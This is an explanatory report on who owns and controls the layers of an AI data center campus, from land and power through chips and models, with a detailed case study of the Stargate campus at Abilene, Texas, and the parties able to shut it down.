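# Who controls an AI campus: landowners, developers, operators and tenants

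## What are the layers of an AI campus, and what counts as control?

An AI campus is a site where several data center buildings share land and a power supply. The buildings hold specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train AI models and then run them for customers. A 200-megawatt campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that it costs roughly $8.2 billion. About $2.2 billion of that pays for the buildings, $0.4 billion for substations and other grid works, and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment.

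Few companies now pay for an entire AI campus. The big cloud companies used to own most of their data centers, but the current boom needs more money than even they can comfortably provide, so property developers, infrastructure funds and private lenders own or finance much of it. AI labs own the least. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both labs rented nearly all of that capacity.

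### The six layers

A campus is easiest to understand from the ground up. The typical holders below have plenty of exceptions.

| Layer | What there is to own | Typical holder | How the next party gets its right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Title to the site | Landowner | Sale or ground lease |
| Power | Substation, grid connection, on-site generators | Landowner, utility or power company | Supply contract, or a term of the lease |
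| Buildings | Shell, electrical rooms, cooling plant | Developer, or a project company that investors own | Building lease or sublease |
| Chips and network | Servers, switches, cabling | Cloud company, sometimes a financing vehicle | Cloud service agreement or chip lease |
| Scheduling software | Programs that assign work to chips | Operator, end user or both | Access under the cloud agreement, or a software license |
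| AI model | The trained weights | End user (the AI lab) | Access for the lab's own customers |

**Land.** The simplest way to transfer a site is to sell it. Crusoe, a data center developer, chose the location for a campus in southeast Wyoming, obtained the approvals and worked out the power strategy, and Google then bought the site. The alternative is a ground lease, under which a tenant rents the land for long enough to justify building on it. The data center company Equinix has signed ground and data center leases that run from 2 to 99 years, according to a filing reproduced on edgar.tools.

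**Power.** A campus needs a high-voltage connection, a substation to bring the voltage down, and often its own generators. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that electricity, more than land, now limits where large training sites can go, because grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure. A landowner with a working grid connection therefore has something much scarcer than land. Some companies supply land and power together. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) describes this arrangement at Abilene, the Texas site of the Stargate project, where Lancium provides land and power infrastructure while Crusoe builds. The two firms plan the same split at Childress, also in Texas, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

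On-site generation adds its own contracts. Some of Anthropic's planned facilities depend on dedicated gas-fired plants, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's share prospectus. Anthropic bears the fuel cost, and some of its power and data center arrangements start with 20-year terms.

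**Buildings and cooling.** An older rack of servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. A modern AI rack draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and needs liquid cooling, so the computers can't run without the cooling plant.

Investors often own this layer through a company that exists only to hold it. Meta first owned all of its Hyperion project in Louisiana, then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl and became the sole tenant, with a series of four-year leases due to start in 2029. Anthropic also plans to lease from investors. Macquarie (2026) announced a platform that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to the lab, and its funds will own the platform together with the Singaporean investor GIC. American data center leases historically ran 10 to 15 years, but AI is shortening them, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related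 lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026).

Two leases with the same rent and term can put different parties in charge of a building's pumps and switchgear. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes three arrangements. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's own property. The landlord may maintain the structure and main systems while the tenant maintains the space it rents. Or the tenant may maintain nearly everything, often because it wants to keep the landlord out once the shell is built.

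**Chips and network.** *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) explains that four to eight GPUs typically make a server, dozens of servers make a rack, and a network joins the racks so that a whole data center can work as one machine. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the largest cloud and internet companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A second group, the "neoclouds", specialises in renting out GPUs, mostly from other people's buildings, so a company can own the chips, the most expensive layer, and still be a tenant. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, was leasing essentially all of its 49 data centers in early 2026.

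Chips sit idle until **scheduling software** assigns them work. Usually, the operator's software allots machines to customers, and the customer's software assigns jobs to those machines. CoreWeave also sells software for assigning jobs. In its *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management described customers who license its cluster software for use across several clouds. Anthropic built its own. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the lab's "orchestration layer" places work on four families of chips at different cloud providers, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier.

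**The model.** The top layer is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The lab normally owns them and, because they are files, can keep copies elsewhere. Moving the computing work is harder. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) rates training as barely portable, because thousands of chips must stay synchronized, and serving finished models as moderately portable.

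### A lease gives possession, a service agreement promises capacity

Rights pass up through these layers mainly by two kinds of contract, and the difference between them matters a lot in a dispute.

A lease gives the tenant exclusive possession of a particular space, while a services agreement usually grants only a license to use space. Under American law, according to Naughton, Smith and Mernin's *Factors To Consider When Structuring Data Center Contracts* (2023), a tenant has a property interest. In most states, a landlord must follow a set process before evicting a tenant, and the lease generally survives foreclosure on a later mortgage unless the parties agree otherwise. A services customer has few or none of these protections and must rely on its contract. Quarles' *The Devil Is In The Data Center Occupancy Agreement* therefore advises customers with any bargaining power to push for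 a lease.

A cloud service agreement gives the customer less control over the equipment than a license for space does. A customer that licenses space may own the servers in it, while a cloud customer uses the operator's chips in the operator's building and holds a promise that a certain amount of computing will be available. If the operator breaks that promise, the customer may well be owed money, but it has no space it can secure or machines it can remove.

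Anthropic has signed up for both kinds of right, and for a third. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, picks the deals out of other companies' filings:

- a cloud services agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for capacity in two data center clusters;
- a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus that belongs to TeraWulf;
- a lease of chips alone, from a financing vehicle that bought them from Google and carries about $35 billion of debt.

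The SpaceX agreement comes to nearly $45 billion over three years at that price. But either party may end it on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Despite its size, the contract on paper commits each side to only about three months at a time.

Naughton and colleagues stress that a contract's terms determine whether it is a lease or a services agreement, and its title is a poor guide. Size used to be a clue, because customers leased whole buildings and took small spaces under services agreements, but many full-building deals now use services agreements too. Some contracts also combine the two. BCLP's *Data center tenancy agreements* (2026) describes the modern data center lease as part property contract and part technology service agreement.

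Accounting terms can also mislead, because a "lease" in a company's accounts may involve no possession of land or buildings. The American standard treats a contract as a lease if it conveys the right to control the use of an identified asset. BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842* breaks that into two tests: the customer must get substantially all the economic benefit of the asset, and must be able to direct its use. A cloud contract can pass both tests for the servers behind it, as Deloitte's *Shooting for the cloud* explains. So figures like the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun by June 2026 don't necessarily represent possession of land or buildings.

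When leases are stacked, a subtenant's right to occupy depends on the lease above it, which may in turn depend on a ground lease. Conventus Law (2017) warns that the end user can lose its right to occupy if the interest above ends, and that a direct contract with the owner is sometimes necessary. Non-disturbance agreements address this risk by having a higher landlord or lender promise to leave a paying tenant in place.

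### Physical, contractual and legal control

"Control" covers three different things here.

*Physical control* is the ability to switch something on or off, with or without permission. A technician who can open the main breaker has it. So does an engineer who can shut down servers from a keyboard in another state.

*Contractual control* is the right under an agreement to switch something on or off, or to make another party do so. Examples include a landlord's right to end a lease after a default and SpaceX's right to give 90 days' notice.

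*Legal control* is the authority of courts, regulators and governments to give orders, regardless of the contracts' terms. The limits of this authority vary by country and statute.

Contractual and legal control overlap in everyday speech because contracts are enforceable at law, but their power comes from different sources. The parties create contractual control by agreeing to it, while legal control binds them whether they agree or not. Cruzes makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) and operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it), and argues that legal sovereignty is of little use without operational sovereignty.

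One party often has one kind of control without the others. A technician may be able to switch off a breaker without having the right to do so. A landlord may have the right to end a lease but still have to wait for a court before removing the tenant. A government can issue an order without having any employees on the site. Contractual or legal control can shut down a site only if someone with physical control acts, willingly or under compulsion.

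### Running takes every layer, stopping may take only one

Chips without electricity are useless, and so is a powered building without chips. Cruzes makes the general point that the upper layers of the stack can use power and cooling more efficiently but cannot get around their limits. In logical terms, the layers are joined by AND:

**running = land AND power AND building AND chips AND scheduler AND model**

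Each term is true when that layer is working and available for the job. If each of the six can be either true or false, there are 64 possible combinations, and the compute runs in exactly one of them. Turned around, the same statement uses OR:

**stopped = no land OR no power OR no building OR no chips OR no scheduler OR no model**

Keeping an AI campus running requires the cooperation of everyone who holds a layer, so a single holder may be able to stop it. Splitting ownership among more companies therefore increases the number that might shut down the machines and makes it harder for any one company to guarantee that the machines stay on.

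The formula is a simplification, and three corrections matter in practice. The first is for backup power. If on-site generators can carry the whole load, "power" in the formula means "grid OR generators", and a utility can't stop the site by disconnecting it. Such backup is the main way to remove a party's ability to stop a site.

How quickly a loss takes effect also depends on the layer. Losing electricity without backup stops the chips at once. Losing the right to the land may begin with a letter and take a long time to affect the machines, if it ever does, because the tenant stays on the site until someone removes it. Contract lengths differ too. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom last five years, compared with 20 for some of its power and facility contracts, according to Global Data Center Hub, so the lab will have to arrange new chips several times during one power deal.

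Finally, part of a campus can stop while the rest keeps running. The buildings share the land and usually the grid connection, so a problem with either may affect all of them, but a dispute over one building's lease need not affect the building next to it.

"Control" of an AI campus can mean three different powers. The *power to stop* the campus is common, because the holder of any layer may have it. The *power to keep it running* is rare. A company comes closest by owning most of the layers itself, as xAI did with its chips before SpaceX acquired it, or by signing contracts that limit when the holders of other layers may withdraw. If one of them breaks its contract anyway, the company has a legal claim, but that won't keep the servers running. The *power to choose who uses the chips* belongs mostly to whoever controls the scheduling of the machines, within the limits of the contracts. A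 utility, for example, can cut off a building's electricity but cannot give its GPUs to a different lab.

For an AI lab, losing that last kind of control can be as damaging as a blackout. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers are also its competitors and could put their own computing needs first. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic at two clusters and trains its own Grok models at one of them. If SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice and kept the capacity for Grok, Anthropic would lose the compute even though the chips were still running.

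## Who holds which layer at the Abilene campus?

Five parties hold different layers of the main Abilene campus. Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and built the substations. Crusoe rents part of that land, puts up the buildings and runs them. A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and a smaller investor called Primary Digital Infrastructure funds the buildings and very probably owns them. Oracle leases all eight buildings and installs the servers, and OpenAI trains and runs its models on those servers.

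Stargate is a $500 billion programme to build AI data centers, not a sixth owner. It has four backers, according to EnergyCapital HTX: OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX. These are investors and companies, although *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), a press release from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, calls Stargate a federal government initiative, presumably because President Trump announced it. The permits, building records and deal announcements for Abilene name neither SoftBank nor MGX as an owner.

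The parties keep their contracts secret, so anyone working out who controls what at the site has to rely on press releases, permits and building registrations, which were written for other purposes. Texas, for example, registers new buildings to check that disabled people can use them, and the "owner" on the form is whoever the applicant named. The registration is decent evidence of ownership, but weaker than a deed.

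### Lancium's land and substations

According to the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, Lancium is the campus's owner and master developer and was leasing about 90 acres to Crusoe (*Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project*, 2024). Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm that represented Crusoe, reports negotiating "a complex ground lease" for the site.

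So unless Lancium has since sold the land, the joint venture doesn't own the ground under its buildings, and its rights depend on a ground lease. It isn't clear who holds that lease now. In March 2025, after the first joint venture deal had closed, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) still described Lancium as leasing land to Crusoe. Crusoe may have transferred the lease to the venture, or kept it and sublet the ground. If Crusoe kept the lease, its default could endanger the venture's rights, and therefore Oracle's, even if both had paid everything they owed. A deed or lease notice in Taylor County's property records would settle the matter.

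Published acreages for the campus run from 90 to 1,100, partly because they measure different things:

- About 90 acres is the ground that Crusoe was leasing in November 2024, when it had announced only two buildings.
- More than 800 acres is the area that Lancium brought inside the city limits in 2021.
- Roughly 1,000 acres is the figure for the eight-building campus in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*.
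- The largest figure, 1,100 acres, comes from a fact sheet by Oracle (2025).

Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a data center directory, mentions that Lancium bought more land in 2025, which may explain some of the growth. Nobody seems to have published the area Crusoe now leases for all eight buildings.

Lancium also built the campus's connection to the grid. By March 2025 it had finished a 200-megawatt substation and was building a 1-gigawatt one, according to the Development Corporation. The smaller substation could power only the first two buildings, so the other six had to wait for the larger one. Baxtel dates the larger substation's completion to March 2026 and lists Lancium as the owner of the land and the electrical infrastructure. It names AEP Texas as the utility that connects the site to the grid ERCOT operates for most of Texas.

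Baxtel's directory is weak evidence that Lancium owns the substation, and the Development Corporation says only that Lancium developed the equipment. If Baxtel is right, grid power for all eight buildings passes through one private company's equipment before it reaches anything that Crusoe, Blue Owl or Oracle holds.

### The joint venture's buildings

Crusoe originally meant to both own and develop the data center, according to Expansion Solutions' *Crusoe to build data center outside Abilene, Texas*, which covers the 2024 plan. Outside investors then provided most of the money, in two rounds.

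The initial round was a $3.4 billion joint venture for two buildings with 206 megawatts, plus a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan Chase arranged. Connect CRE's *JV Building 1M-SF Abilene Data Center* calls the deal a "forward takeout", a commitment by investors to take over a project from its developer before it is finished. Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure would sponsor the buildings, while Crusoe would design, build and operate them.

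In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the venture had grown to $15 billion and would add six buildings. This time Crusoe was named as a sponsor, alongside Blue Owl's funds and Primary. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes the expanded project as eight buildings with 32 data halls and 300 megawatts of on-site generation, all leased long-term to a single tenant.

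None of these announcements gives the partners' shares or says which decisions need every partner's agreement, which makes it hard to tell who controls the campus. Crusoe runs the buildings, but if Blue Owl can dismiss it as building operator, Crusoe's position is much weaker than it looks.

The venture may hold its property through two companies listed in state building records. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2025) lists Abilene DC 1, LLC as the owner of an administration building from the first phase. For building 7, the department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, a name that matches the six later buildings. Both companies look like project companies, which can borrow against the one asset they hold, and both use an address on Fillmore Street in Denver that Crusoe gives as its own in other state filings.

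A shared address suggests that Crusoe manages these companies, but it doesn't prove that Crusoe owns them. The building 7 record dates from 17 April 2025, five weeks before Crusoe announced the second round of investment, and the company's owners may have changed when that deal closed. The simplest reading is that the joint venture owns the project companies, which own the buildings, but no public chart of the structure confirms this.

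The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state award, reports that Abilene and Taylor County granted Lancium tax abatements in 2021 and amended them in 2025 to admit other developers, including Crusoe, but it doesn't identify the legal owner of each building. The city has a large stake in the campus's success, because the corporation expects the finished campus to bring in $22.6 million a year in property tax, equal to 32 percent of the city's property tax budget for fiscal 2025.

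The same application lists a total investment of more than $47 billion in the eight buildings, about three times the joint venture's $15 billion. Most of the difference is presumably computing equipment. If so, the venture owns the buildings but paid for a minority of what is on the site.

### An association holds the gas plant's permit

Abilene has its own gas-fired power plant. Kirkland & Ellis put its capacity at 300 megawatts, while O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, puts it at 350. According to Oracle's fact sheet, the plant will eventually provide backup power. Even at 350 megawatts, it could supply less than a third of the 1.2-gigawatt campus's power.

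The plant's permit file contains the best public evidence about its owner. Abilene DC 1, LLC applied for the operating permit. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center to Abilene Data Center Campus*, an environmental consultant's later notice to the state (Meszaros, 2025), reports that ownership passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association on 24 June 2025. ("Longhorn" is the site's name in the state's files.) In American property development, a master association usually manages what several owners on one site share. The plant would fit that description well, since it serves eight buildings with more than one project company behind them.

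It is harder to tell who controls the association. Its general counsel has a Crusoe e-mail address and a Crusoe manager signs its forms, but its postal address is in Chicago and the transfer form lists the new owner as unaffiliated with the old one. Perhaps the building owners control the association together and Crusoe does its paperwork. This is a guess, because the file contains no list of members or voting rights.

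The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* makes the association, whoever its members are, the permit holder, with authority to operate the plant and a duty to meet the permit's conditions. The regulator would therefore address an order about the plant's emissions to the association, not to Oracle or OpenAI.

The association has also asked for permission to run five of the turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year each, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Those five together produce about 170 megawatts, so diesel would keep a small part of the campus running if the gas supply were interrupted.

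Newer generating equipment may end up with a different owner. A separate *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, also from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, lists Crusoe Energy Systems LLC as the applicant for additional generators at the site. A permit application doesn't prove ownership, but this one means the association won't necessarily own every power source on the campus.

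### Oracle's servers and OpenAI's models

The Development Corporation identifies the tenant as Oracle, while Blue Owl's lawyers describe it only as a "Fortune 100" cloud company. Press reports put the lease at 15 years. The joint venture partners' lawyers say only that it is "long-term".

Crusoe and Oracle operate different layers of the Abilene campus. Crusoe operates the buildings and is responsible for the power and cooling inside them. Oracle runs the servers as part of its cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. Connect CRE calls Crusoe the operator and Tom's Hardware names Oracle, and both are right about the layer they describe.

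Oracle very likely owns the chips too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user, and RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports that Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025. Delivery doesn't prove ownership, however, and no purchase contract or lender's filing is public.

Oracle owned the first chips at Abilene, but it may not own all the chips in the later buildings. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* reports that Oracle's funding plan for fiscal 2027 to 2030, a period that covers buildings 5 to 8, relies partly on vendor financing and on hardware that customers provide. A customer that provides its own hardware may well keep title to it. However, the plan covers Oracle's whole business and doesn't mention chips at Abilene, so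 it doesn't show whether those arrangements apply to this campus.

The published chip counts vary widely because they describe different things. Norton Rose Fulbright's figure of up to 100,000 GPUs per building dates from October 2024, early in construction. By May 2025 Crusoe was giving a maximum of 50,000 per building. Its announcement refers to 50,000 "NVL72s", which are racks of 72 chips each, but that would put 3.6 million chips in one building, so Crusoe must have meant chips. Eight buildings at 50,000 each would hold up to 400,000.

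Epoch AI puts the campus at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, counting each GB200 as roughly two and a half. That is about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, which is consistent with 50,000 physical chips in each. Only Oracle's count comes from deliveries. According to Stocktwits' *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*, Oracle's chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in December 2025 that the company had delivered 96,000 GB200s, close to what two full buildings would hold.

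OpenAI holds the top layer, the models, and uses the chips under an agreement with Oracle. The two companies have not made public the agreement's terms or how they divide the scheduling of jobs. Oracle's fact sheet confirms that the campus runs on Oracle's cloud platform, but OpenAI may well run its own scheduling software on top.

Oracle was the intended tenant from the start, according to Raffetto (2025) in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*. According to press reports in 2024, Oracle would rent the servers to Microsoft, which would supply them to OpenAI. This arrangement made sense when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft and OpenAI have since become less closely tied, and OpenAI now deals with Oracle directly.

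The land, buildings and servers stayed where they were when Microsoft left the chain, but Microsoft could no longer withhold the compute or redirect it to its own models.

### Oracle has delivered six of the eight buildings

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Crusoe starts buildings 1 and 2, about 200 MW | Crusoe |
| March 2025 | Crusoe starts buildings 3 to 8, for a total of 1.2 GW | Crusoe |
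| September 2025 | Building 1 is running | Oracle |
| December 2025 | Building 2 is fully running | Epoch AI's estimate |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 are running | Epoch AI's estimate |
| September 2026 | Oracle has delivered six buildings, 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call, as Epoch AI quotes it |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 are running | Epoch AI's estimate, which Oracle has not confirmed |

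The firmest recent figure comes from Oracle's earnings call of 10 September 2026, when Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of total capacity. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready, since Oracle supplies the chips, not the buildings.

That percentage implies a full campus of 824 megawatts, counting only the computing equipment. The advertised 1.2 gigawatts is much higher because it is the campus's total power capacity, which also supplies cooling and everything else on the site.

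Six buildings can safely be counted as running. Buildings 7 and 8 are plausibly running too, but this is less certain. In March 2026, building 8 looked to Epoch AI about as finished as building 3 had the previous September, and building 3 started running roughly seven months after that. On that basis, Epoch AI expected both buildings to be running by early November. Oracle gave no date for them in September, and on 20 November it described construction at Abilene as close to completion, which suggests some work remained. The state's record for building 7 lists a planned completion date of 21 December 2026.

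The companies may announce that buildings are live before the machines in them are running. Crusoe declared the two-building first phase live on 30 September 2025, one week after Oracle's fact sheet listed only one building in operation. Satellite images from that week still showed trucks and construction equipment at building 2.

### How Microsoft became OpenAI's neighbor

In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a "potential" expansion of 600 megawatts near the eight buildings. Crusoe went ahead with the site before anyone had publicly committed to it. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a ninth data center of 738,382 square feet, registered on 17 December 2025, with construction due to start in February 2026. It would be 50% larger than building 7.

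Bloomberg and Reuters reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned the Abilene expansion after slow financing negotiations and a change in OpenAI's needs. Oracle called the coverage false, but the details it gave were about the original eight buildings, which it said were on schedule. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding at Abilene but had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

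Crusoe looked for another tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the space. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take two new buildings beside the OpenAI campus, with their own 900-megawatt power plant. These bring the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft's project is 50% larger than the one OpenAI dropped, so Crusoe must also have changed its plan.

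The new buildings appear to have a separate project company. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Abilene DC9, LLC as the owner of two power plant support buildings at the same address as building 9. Lancium owns this land too, according to EnergyCapital HTX.

OpenAI's power over the expansion was the power to decline it. After it did, Crusoe found another occupant, a company that OpenAI increasingly competes with. OpenAI and Oracle may have had some right to object or to match a rival's offer, but nothing public suggests that they did. Money can also buy influence over the site. Nvidia, a chip supplier with no land or lease at Abilene, reportedly paid a deposit that apparently let it reserve the space while Crusoe decided who would occupy it.

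A developer can choose who occupies a space until it signs a tenant. Oracle has leased all eight existing buildings, so Crusoe and its partners can't bring in Microsoft or anyone else while that lease stands. Whether Oracle could give the servers to another customer depends on its contract with OpenAI.

Lancium decides which developers may build on its land. In their 2025 announcement, Lancium and the Development Corporation called Crusoe the first specialty developer on the campus, "with more to follow". ServerNews reports that Lancium has picked a different developer, QTS, for its campus in Turkey, Texas. Whether Lancium can also veto a developer's tenants would depend on the ground lease.

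Crusoe (2026) describes its 270-acre, 1-gigawatt project with Lancium at Childress as building on the Abilene model. The division of labor is more explicit than at Abilene. According to w.media's *Crusoe and Lancium plan to build a new AI data center* (2026), Lancium will own the land, secure the grid connection and manage the energy infrastructure, while Crusoe will be responsible for the data center. ServerNews names Meta as the expected user. The landowner and developer can evidently keep their roles from one campus to the next even when the AI company changes.

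### The ownership map

The table covers the eight buildings that serve OpenAI. "Probable" marks a holder whom the evidence points to without settling the matter.

| Layer | Holder | Kind of right | Source | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | Ownership, with a ground lease to Crusoe | Development Corporation of Abilene; Norton Rose Fulbright | The ground lease, and who holds it now |
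| Substations | Lancium (probable) | Ownership | Development Corporation of Abilene; Baxtel | Title, and the power supply contracts |
| Gas plant | Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association (probable) | Ownership and the operating permit | Meszaros; Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | The association's members and voting rules |
| Buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary, through project companies (probable) | Ownership of buildings on leased land | Crusoe; Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation | The partners' shares and veto rights |
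| Running the buildings | Crusoe | Contract with the building owners | Connect CRE | The contract, and who can end it |
| Use of the buildings | Oracle | Lease, reportedly for 15 years | Kirkland & Ellis; Development Corporation of Abilene | The lease |
| Chips and servers | Oracle (probable) | Ownership | Epoch AI | Purchase contracts and any lenders' claims |
| Scheduling software | Oracle, perhaps with OpenAI | Control of the cloud platform | Oracle | How the two divide the job |
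| Models | OpenAI | Ownership of the models, and use of the chips by contract | Oracle; Epoch AI | The agreement with Oracle |

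## Who can physically stop the computers?

Several companies operate the switches between the power grid and the chips at Abilene. Electricity comes in from a transmission line and passes through a campus substation and a building's switchgear to a rack of servers. Engineers, who may be in another state, send commands separately over network links. At every step, someone with staff on site or a login can shut something down. The steps differ in how much stops, how quickly it stops, and how long it takes to restart.

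The table is ordered from the grid down to a single job. The times are rough estimates for this kind of equipment, because none of the companies has published switching or restart times for Abilene.

| Point of control | Who normally works it at Abilene | What stops | How fast | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | AEP Texas, on its own decision or ERCOT's instruction | Up to the whole campus, except what backup power can carry | Under a second | Hours, in stages |
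| Campus substation | Lancium or its contractor (probable) | One building, several or all | Under a second | Hours, or much longer if a transformer fails |
| Gas plant | Crusoe's plant staff (probable) | Nothing while the grid can carry the load, otherwise the buildings the plant supplies | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Building switchgear | Crusoe, with Oracle overseeing | A data hall or a building | Under a second, or minutes if batteries take over | Hours |
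| Cooling | Crusoe, with Oracle overseeing | A data hall or a building | Minutes or less | Hours, or days if equipment needs repair |
| Rack power | Oracle's technicians | One rack of 72 chips | Seconds | Minutes to an hour |
| Remote server management | Oracle's administrators | One server or many | Seconds to minutes | Minutes |
| Scheduler | Oracle for machines, probably OpenAI for jobs | A job or a group of machines | Seconds | Minutes |
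| The lab's job controls | OpenAI | One job | Seconds | Minutes, from the last saved copy |

### The grid connection and the substation

AEP Texas, the local utility, can cut power to the campus by opening the circuit breakers that connect it to the transmission grid. ERCOT runs that grid but owns none of the lines, so it acts by instructing utilities and large users. Rules determine when either is allowed to cut the power.

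Mortenson, a contractor, built the campus's two substations for Lancium. Its *Abilene Data Center Development* lists a 200-megawatt substation at 138 kilovolts and a 1-gigawatt one at 345 kilovolts. An outage on one line therefore would not necessarily cut power to the whole campus. But losing the larger substation would remove five-sixths of the grid capacity, and public sources don't show whether the smaller one could supply buildings 3 to 8.

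Five main transformers at the larger substation lower the voltage for the buildings. The station also has a spare transformer, already in service, and a transfer bus, a conductor that lets operators shift load from one transformer to another. With this design, operators can take one transformer out of service with little or no interruption to the buildings. They have needed both the spare and the bus because three of the five main transformers were temporary units when the station reached full power on 10 March 2026. Mortenson expected to finish replacing them by October.

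The same operator can stop one building by disconnecting its feeders, the lines that supply it with power, while its neighbors keep running. The companies haven't said who works these controls. Lancium, the probable owner, once planned an active role. When it broke ground, it intended the campus to be a "controllable load resource", a large user whose demand rises and falls with the grid's needs, according to EnergyTech's *Lancium Breaks Ground on Company's Abilene Clean Campus*. It expected tenants whose computing could pause when the grid ran short. There is no public sign that OpenAI's eight buildings work this way.

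If Lancium controls the substation, it can cut power to a building by opening its feeder, but it can't choose which AI model runs there. Cutting power stops every job in the building. Restoring it doesn't restart them, because Oracle still has to bring up the servers and OpenAI still has to launch its work.

A data center can also disconnect from the grid without shutting down its computers. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia briefly disturbed the voltage, and about 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid. No utility had ordered this. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that protective equipment at many separate sites had moved the load to backup power. A similar fault in July 2026 disconnected more than 3 gigawatts, the largest such event on record. Backup supplies are meant to keep the computers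 running through such a transfer, but at Abilene the backup is much smaller than the load.

### The gas plant could carry two or three buildings

The on-site plant has a capacity of 360.5 megawatts. Lockwood's notes on Stargate attribute that figure to the permit application of January 2025, and Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a unit of the same size as operating. The figure also fits the equipment. The five turbines that may burn diesel make about 170 megawatts, and five Solar Titan 350 turbines would supply the other 190, or 38 megawatts each. The lower figures of 300 and 350 megawatts in earlier accounts were probably rounded or out of date.

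The plant's share of the campus's 1.2 gigawatts is easy to work out:

- 360.5 MW ÷ 1,200 MW ≈ 30 percent of the campus
- 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings = 150 MW for an average building
- 360.5 MW ÷ 150 MW ≈ 2.4 buildings

Two buildings could run at full power with about 60 megawatts to spare, enough to keep running if a turbine stopped. A third could also run in mild weather. The computing equipment in each building draws 103 megawatts, so three need 309, which leaves 51.5 megawatts, or 17 percent overhead, for cooling and everything else. Mughees and colleagues assume 10 to 20 percent in their worked example, but Abilene's advertised total allows about 46 percent, presumably to handle the hottest days and provide some margin.

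The operators could also use the plant to power all eight buildings while leaving the chips idle. A facility with its chips switched on but idle draws roughly 20 to 25 percent of its full load, which for this campus would be 240 to 300 megawatts. The plant could in theory supply that much, but only if the campus wiring lets it feed every building, and the companies haven't published how the campus is wired.

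If an outage left only the plant running, someone would have to decide which buildings stayed on, and Crusoe's staff would probably carry out that decision. Oracle leases all eight buildings, so it has an interest in setting an order of priority beforehand, but no public document gives one.

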